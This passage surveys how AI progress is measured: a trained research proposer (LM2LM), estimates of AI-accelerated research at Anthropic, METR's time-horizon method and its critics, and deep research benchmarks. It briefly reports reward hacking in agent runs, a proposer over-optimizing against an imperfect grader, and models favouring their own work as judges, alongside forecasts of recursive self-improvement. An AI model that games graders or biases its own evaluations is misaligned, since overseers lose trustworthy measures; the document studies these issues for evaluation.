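| Qwen with 300 past results in context | 4.0 | 16.5 | 40.8% |
| Qwen trained to imitate past successes | −23.0 | 9.7 | 66.5% |
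| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 29.6% |
| Qwen trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39.2% |

The trained Qwen model has by far the highest average on these tasks, but it beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 51.7% of situations, so its lead must come from much larger gains in a minority of them. On diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, it won 72.2% of the time. Imitating past successes did not reliably help on either kind of task, perhaps because a few hundred examples are too few and a change that suits one model can harm another.

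The corrections during training were essential. Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-6 Sol read only the first 100 results throughout. Early on, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by the end it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It overrated one change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the proposer came to include that change in 79% of its proposals for that family of models. When the researchers tested the change and added the bad result to the set, the share fell to 8%. The proposer had over-optimized against an imperfect grader, a problem usually remedied by testing the proposals that score highest.

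LM2LM cost $40,100 in experiments and predictions, a third less than collecting 300 real results, but the saving shrinks to about 6% once reinforcement learning is included. The method also does not form a closed loop, because the experiments improved small models rather than the proposer, and LM2LM learned to make single proposals but not to run a whole research project.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

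Inside AI companies, agents already do much of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also too high.

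Outside researchers disagree about what such figures imply. Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that if the extra lines of code are as good as the old ones, standard economic models imply that researchers work more than twice as fast, though some colleagues there disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold speed-up as very unlikely, where that means AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster. Experiments have not settled the matter. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. The tools probably speed them up now, but a repeat of the experiment gave only weak evidence of how much, partly because lower pay affected who took part.

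Claude does best on research tasks with a fixed goal. When Anthropic asked its models to make a training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The models' judgment about what to do next has improved less clearly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for the next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

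Faster coding also does not speed up the rest of a project. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half of a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on the main public measurement, an index combining many benchmarks, the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable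 analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors.

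Part of the increase may instead come from the faster trend of reasoning models, because METR's baseline period includes the switch to them. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress have sped up, seemingly because reasoning models improve two to three times faster than other models. The doubling may also not extend to other companies. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it.

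As recently as August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). That does not directly contradict METR's figure, which compares the present with the past and includes causes other than AI. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

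### Forecasts of runaway improvement

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, go well beyond these measurements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's doubling. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Progress on algorithms depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

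The result depends heavily on the assumed square root. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, the same reasoning would give a result of about three to five times before the final adjustment. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate, but both METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, and Anthropic itself treat such self-reports with caution.

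Whether the speed-up feeds on itself depends on how much extra research improves the algorithms. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same computers do twice as much of it. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the algorithms' efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless companies keep adding computers. Experiments that need a fixed amount of computing power make the slower outcome more likely. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

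Published forecasts vary accordingly. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. All three projections assume that recent trends will continue, and the public data on the main trend cover only one company over one year. But cautious forecasts have not been reliable either. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

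## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Forecasts of fast AI progress often start from a METR chart that measures agents in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. Ordinary benchmarks rarely allow such comparisons, because few are both easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones.

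### From timed experts to a 50% horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate instead, usually from an expert.
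2. Staff choose a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each test task about six to eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.
3. Models, keyword searches and people look for reward hacking in the runs. Human reviewers check the suspicious ones and change the score where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

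A single slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

In a sensitivity analysis from March 2026, METR explains the curve, a logistic function that can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variations on each other, so each task in a large family counts for less. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

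$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/b}.$$

With $h = 12$ hours and $b = 0.6$, which is close to the fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or about 1.2 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is thus reliable, in the fairly weak sense of succeeding 80% of the time, only on tasks of about an hour. This result depends heavily on the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length for the original tasks, which is 0.87 in this formula. With that slope, the 80% horizon would be 2.4 hours.

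The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that figure is unreliable. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of tasks impossible, no agent could reach a 99% success rate at any length.

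### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do the task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks, whereas the pass@k formula with $p = 0.5$ would predict success on nearly all of them.

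METR times people who are new to the project and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who knows the code. An agent that can do two hours of a newcomer's work may save that employee much less time. Delegation also requires a success rate above 50% when mistakes are serious or hard to detect, and the January note suggests that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

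The horizon applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same note reports fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. In some areas, human time hardly predicts success. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's author still does not know why. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis of other fields if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models.

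A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

### Shorter doubling times

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it had 170 tasks, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, as published in January 2026:

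| Model | First task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so growth looked faster. Although the models themselves had not changed, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for those released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured trend depends partly on the choice of tasks.

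Opus 4.6 then brought the method close to its limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

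METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is between the two recent rates from January. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

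Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Agents would get there in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The original trend, starting from the weaker models of early 2025, pointed to 2030.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

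By March 2026, the choice of tasks and statistical methods had started to considerably affect the results for the best models. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did very well on these, and it is generally good at optimization tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR considers the results legitimate and suspects that they mainly show how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That seems right, but it also means that the 12-hour figure is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

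The logistic curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, on which the curve predicts almost certain success. Fitting those failures makes the curve less steep, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

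The human completion times are another weak point. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest times in a noisy set are probably overestimates, just as the highest score in a large group usually includes some luck, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone, which is at the very bottom of the published confidence interval. The correction is very uncertain because it adds more noise to the data and extrapolates backwards to estimate the result without noise.

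Human times can also be underestimated. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor moves every model's horizon by that factor and doesn't change the growth rate.

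An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, it would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### What critics dispute

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely share the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, so part of the dispute is about what other people infer from the chart. Some critics also question the statistics.

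*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit, because the fit converts each additional task a new model solves into a longer horizon on a logarithmic scale. This is partly right. If a benchmark's task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a steady rise in the share of tasks solved will look like exponential growth in the horizon. But the fit does not use release dates, so it cannot make the rise steady over time. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, although they criticize the method in other ways.

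Their own objection is that equal steps on the chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and let difficulty vary freely with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on new families of tasks better than the best of METR's versions on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the new method matters more for the history of the trend than for current models.

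Nguyen and Fithian also warn against extending the line. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks at the time. It could be as flat over some range of longer tasks as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, and a modest improvement would then raise the horizon sharply.

Several growth curves can also fit the same past horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares three. The curve with a constant doubling time reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, while the two with accelerating growth reach it in November 2027 and January 2028. The three predictions for a 125-year horizon range from December 2029 to July 2032.

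The same critic points out that "80% success" can mean the success rate on a task of average difficulty or on a task picked at random. Suppose an agent solves three tasks of equal length 100%, 85% and 10% of the time. Its success rate is 85% on the middle task but only 65% on a random one. METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length, easy and hard tasks together, so its figure is closer to the success rate on a random task, although the critic thinks it roughly describes the task of average difficulty.

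METR's author concedes much of this in the January note. The author could not say whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. The author still trusts the long-run growth rate, because it is measured across a several-thousandfold range of horizons, where errors big enough to invalidate a comparison between two models matter much less. The author is more sceptical about horizons of months or years. Work of that length usually involves other people, but METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with anyone, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean.

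### Internal data from OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most direct challenge to extrapolating the trend. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research tasks. Naam extrapolates from Epoch AI's benchmark index to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central estimates for the companies' internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which makes the METR figure 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

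The 26.7-hour figure is not a METR measurement, and it is well above 16 hours, the the point beyond which METR considered its own results unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks at every length are impossible as stated, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one possible objection.

Even so, it would take many impossible tasks to explain a thirtyfold gap between the same models on different work. METR has said that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work and that agents do worse on messy tasks, so a large gap does not contradict its measurements. But the gap is a strong reason not to use the chart to predict how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations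 imply, though this is a short period at one company.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's time-horizon tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. The January note therefore concludes that an automatically graded benchmark will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard to achieve.

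METR has therefore added tasks that are hard to grade automatically. On one open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research and report-writing task called Sunlight and a benchmark of conceptual argument. Its assessment of that model relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Much of METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic also relied mainly on information from the company.

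The November update included tasks of this kind that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. This account is second-hand, so "none" may be stronger than METR's own wording. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

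These weaknesses matter for the forecasts of self-improvement because choosing a research direction and designing a good test are both hard to reward automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study on the limits of resampling, told the magazine that the results on open-ended tasks were no surprise, and welcomed the more creative evaluations. Progress on these tasks will also be harder to measure. Agents can attempt a coding task hundreds of times overnight, but researchers have to read every proposed evaluation and may disagree about its quality.

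### Longer projects and real jobs

Other benchmarks, such as FrontierSWE, use longer tasks but still score them automatically. MirrorCode, from Epoch AI, has agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The original program can supply the expected output for any input, so evaluators can check a very large project without writing a detailed specification. The agent also has a clearer goal than it would in most software projects.

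An open-world evaluation also has no automatic scoring. The agent does one long job under ordinary conditions, such as on live websites, and people study the trajectory to see where the agent succeeded or needed help. They can then distinguish a serious failure of judgement from a trivial obstacle, such as a login page that blocks automated visitors. But a few expensive runs can't provide a success rate, and another team may be unable to repeat them after a website changes. Open-world evaluations are most useful for showing that something is possible, or for finding failures that a benchmark should test for.

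Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. These percentages measure the quality of the work, not the share of tasks completed acceptably.

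The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index would not have shown the 17-point difference. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so an evaluation that used the same models as judges might have hidden the problem. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organization, and the models could well rank differently on another employer's tasks.

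Tests like this one check whether an employer could use the result, while a time horizon measures the difficulty of the well-defined tasks an agent can complete. An agent may do 80% of a report well and still save its employer little time if finding and fixing the other 20% takes as long as writing the report.

### Common faults of agent benchmarks

In January 2026, METR revised its task set, removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and changing 53 others. Thirteen of those changes affected only the estimate of human time. Most of the other changes addressed confusing instructions, scoring mistakes or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. An impossible task lowers every agent's score, while a faulty scoring program raises the scores of agents that exploit it, so these faults do not cancel out. Broken tasks also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks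 are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half of the failures of one that scores 90%.

A model may have seen a task's answers during training, or an agent may find them online during the test, as some did in Kouremetis's cybersecurity experiments. To limit leaks, METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and, when testing open-weight models, uses only providers that do not store the data. However, outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for mistakes. A few published examples help readers judge the rest only if the examples are typical, and the RE-Bench results suggest that METR's public tasks were not typical for Opus 4.6.

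Many benchmarks report a score without its cost. They rank an agent that solves 65% of tasks at $20 each above one that solves 60% at $1 each, though most users would choose the cheaper agent, or use the expensive one only where the cheaper one fails. Scores can also rise substantially with the token budget, so results from different budgets are not directly comparable. METR checks that each agent had enough tokens, but it does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the provider and the setup.

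Scaffolds complicate comparisons too. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. All the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more tasks with the old software.

Evaluators can give every model the same scaffold, but it may suit some models better than others. They can also look for a good scaffold for each model, as METR does. This comes closer to measuring what each model can do, but the result depends on how much effort went into the search. If a company tunes its own model's scaffold for weeks and runs a competitor's model with default settings, the difference in their scores may be mostly due to the tuning.

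## Evaluating deep research agents

A deep research agent takes a question, searches many sources and returns either a hard-to-find answer or a report with citations. Suppose a city council wants to know how charging cars to enter the centre has affected shops in other cities. The agent divides the question into parts and writes search queries for each. The search tool returns links with short extracts (snippets), and the agent opens the pages that look useful. It takes notes, searches again when it finds a mention of a study it hasn't seen, and then writes a report that links claims to the pages they came from.

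Many reports could answer the same research question well, so evaluators have no answer key. A report may leave out the most important study, and a reader who doesn't know the subject won't notice. Checking one long report properly can take an expert hours. Evaluators therefore either use questions with one short answer or divide report quality into criteria that a judge can score separately.

### Questions built backwards from an answer

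BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers. People wrote each question by starting from its answer. For example, a writer might pick a lighthouse and find that it dates from the 1860s, that a storm destroyed its first tower, and that one of its keepers later published a cookbook. Each fact fits other lighthouses, but all three together probably fit only one. Anyone who has the name can confirm it with a few searches, while an agent that has only the question may have to check hundreds of lighthouses. The writer can't be certain that no other lighthouse fits, so a valid answer may occasionally count as wrong.

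*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's creators confirmed that neither ChatGPT nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve its questions. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 88.0% on BrowseComp alone and 93.3% as a team of agents, and GPT-5.5 had scored 84.4%, according to R&D World (2026). In September, the agentic search section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covered Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO, a set of open-ended research tasks, but not BrowseComp.

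A right answer on BrowseComp shows that an agent can find an obscure fact, but the council's agent also has to decide which studies to trust, what to do when they disagree and when it has read enough. BrowseComp measures none of this, and a lucky guess also gets full marks.

*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) introduces LiveDRBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, such as finding the research papers that use every dataset on a list. The evaluator treats the result as a list of claims and ignores the report's style. This is more objective than grading the whole text, but it doesn't measure how well the agent explains and weighs what it found.

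### Comparison with a reference report

DeepResearch Bench grades whole reports on 100 PhD-level problems in 22 fields, using RACE to measure the quality of each report and FACT to evaluate its citations (*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, 2025).

For RACE, a model judge marks the agent's report and a reference report on the same question for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they follow the instructions. If the agent's report gets a total of $s$ and the reference gets $s_{\text{ref}}$, the score is

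$$100 \times \frac{s}{s + s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one that earns half the reference's marks scores 33. Scores therefore bunch together, and a report that scores 48 is nearly as good as the reference. The score also depends on the choice of reference, since the judge may undervalue a report that takes a different but equally good approach.

FACT pairs each cited claim with the page it cites, and a judge reads the page to decide whether it supports the claim. The benchmark reports both the share and the number of citations that are supported. The share alone would rank a report with five citations, all supported, and 50 uncited claims above one with 45 supported citations out of 50.

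### Expert criteria and penalties

Instead of a reference report, ResearchRubrics uses criteria that experts wrote for each task. A judge decides how far the report meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the judge's verdict is $s_i$, from 0 to 1, a rubric with penalties can be scored as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Suppose the council's rubric gives 5 points for comparing shop sales with those in a similar area without a charge, 3 for covering at least three cities and 2 for separating shops from restaurants. It deducts 4 for presenting a forecast as a measured result. A report that meets the first two criteria but incurs the penalty scores $(5+3-4)/10 = 0.4$. A narrower report that meets only the first criterion and avoids the penalty scores higher, at 0.5. If the penalty were 2, the first report would score higher,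 at 0.6. DRACO also grades research with rubrics.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for three commercial services. The third benchmark, ResearchQA, measures how many rubric points an answer to a scholarly question covers.

| Service | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.8 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.9 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
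| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 48.7 | 75.3 |

Gemini ranks first on two benchmarks and last on the third. On DeepResearch Bench, Gemini's average score corresponds to about 95% of the reference report's marks and Perplexity's to about 73%, a much larger gap than the 6.5-point difference between their scores suggests. Small differences in scores mean little, because the scores come from different papers and companies update these services often.

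### Breadth and depth in DRBench Pro

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write. A simple share of criteria met also can't show whether a report missed a whole part of the subject or only some details. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, used Wikipedia to produce a structured rubric automatically:

1. Starting from one article, Claude Opus 4.8 selects 50 linked articles, then up to five links from each of those and up to five more from each of the next. The result is a tree of about 1,500 articles.
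2. Claude picks ten of the 50 main branches that would make a coherent research task, and writes a question about their broader themes without listing the articles.
3. Each link in these branches becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two articles. A question has about 306 criteria on average.
4. The agent sees only the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marks each criterion as covered or not.

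Breadth $B$ gives all ten branches equal weight, so a branch with many links can't dominate. Depth $D$ gives more weight to the lines of inquiry that the report follows furthest, and reduces the credit for later links if the report skips one on the way. The score for a question is the geometric mean,

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}.$$

A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth scores 40%, while the ordinary average would be 50%. Broad coverage therefore can't fully make up for weak depth.

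Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score of the 16 agents, at 57.0%, with 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 followed with 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.5%. These scores are an imperfect measure of report quality. The agents had to cover hundreds of relationships that they couldn't see, so a short report that gave its reader exactly what they needed could score much lower, and false statements don't reduce the score.

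The tools made a large difference to the score. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a scaffold that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Part of this gain may come from searching Wikipedia, which also supplied the criteria.

### Consulting work with deliberate traps

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested whether agents' reports were good enough for a client. Experts wrote 70 management consulting tasks, each with two to four files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. The files contain traps, for example two tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the text. Some calculations need a weighted average, and an agent that uses a simple one gets a plausible but wrong number.

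Each report went through about 15 fixed yes-or-no checks. A former consultant also gave it marks from 0 to 3 for data, analysis, relevance, execution and format, and a second expert reviewed the grading. If $V$ is the percentage of checks passed and $\bar r$ is the average mark, the combined score is

$$0.5\,V + 0.5 \times \frac{\bar r}{3} \times 100,$$

but it drops to zero if any mark is 0. A report is acceptable if it has no zeros, an average mark of at least 2.5 and at least 80% of the checks passed.

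For example, a report that passes 12 of 15 checks with marks of 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 scores 83 and is acceptable. If the expert changes the mark for data to 0 because the agent invented a figure, the score becomes 0. This rule is harsh, but a single error can ruin a consulting report. In one task, a miscalculated revenue figure could have led a company to commit about €4.5 billion.

| Agent | Acceptable reports | Checks passed | Combined score | Score without the zero rule |
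|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 15.7% | 60.2% | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 12.9% | 58.2% | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 12.9% | 48.6% | 38.5 | 50.2 |

The difference in acceptable reports is two out of 70. On 45 of the tasks, no agent produced an acceptable report. The combined scores differ much more, largely because 41.4% of Claude's reports and 30.0% of Gemini's had at least one zero, compared with 10.0% of o3's.

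The agents' ranking also depended on the type of task. Gemini averaged 68.0 and Claude 12.8 on tasks with a strict output format, but Claude averaged 65.0 and Gemini 19.5 on tasks where the agent first had to work out missing quantities. The experts' comments indicate that Claude failed to read the supplied files in 27 of the 70 tasks, so its low score is partly due to file handling. All three agents are older than the best current ones.

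### How well the graders agree with experts

Most of these benchmarks use a model as the judge, and its verdicts may differ from an expert's. Huang and colleagues compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 criteria from 12 reports. They used macro-F1, which balances missed and mistaken verdicts for each category and is 1 when the judge makes no errors:

| Judge | Covered or not | With "partly covered" as a third option |
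|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

All three did better with the simpler choice, which is why the benchmark counts partial coverage as none.

Judges can get individual criteria right and still rank reports badly if the rubric measures the wrong thing. To check for this, three experts rated 72 of the reports without using the rubric verdicts. DRBench Pro's measures put about 85% to 88% of pairs of reports in the same order as the experts did, ignoring ties. For overall quality, its score, which uses the structure of the subject, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.60 for a simple share of criteria met.

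Judges can also compare two reports directly. In *CompareDR* (2026), which has 360 reports from nine systems, the automatic evaluator agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences (86%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be between about 77% and 92%. The evaluator did worse on reports that the researchers had deliberately revised, with a macro-F1 of 64.2%. A direct comparison can reward a finding that no rubric anticipated, but the judge may favour whichever report it reads first, so it should read each pair in both orders.

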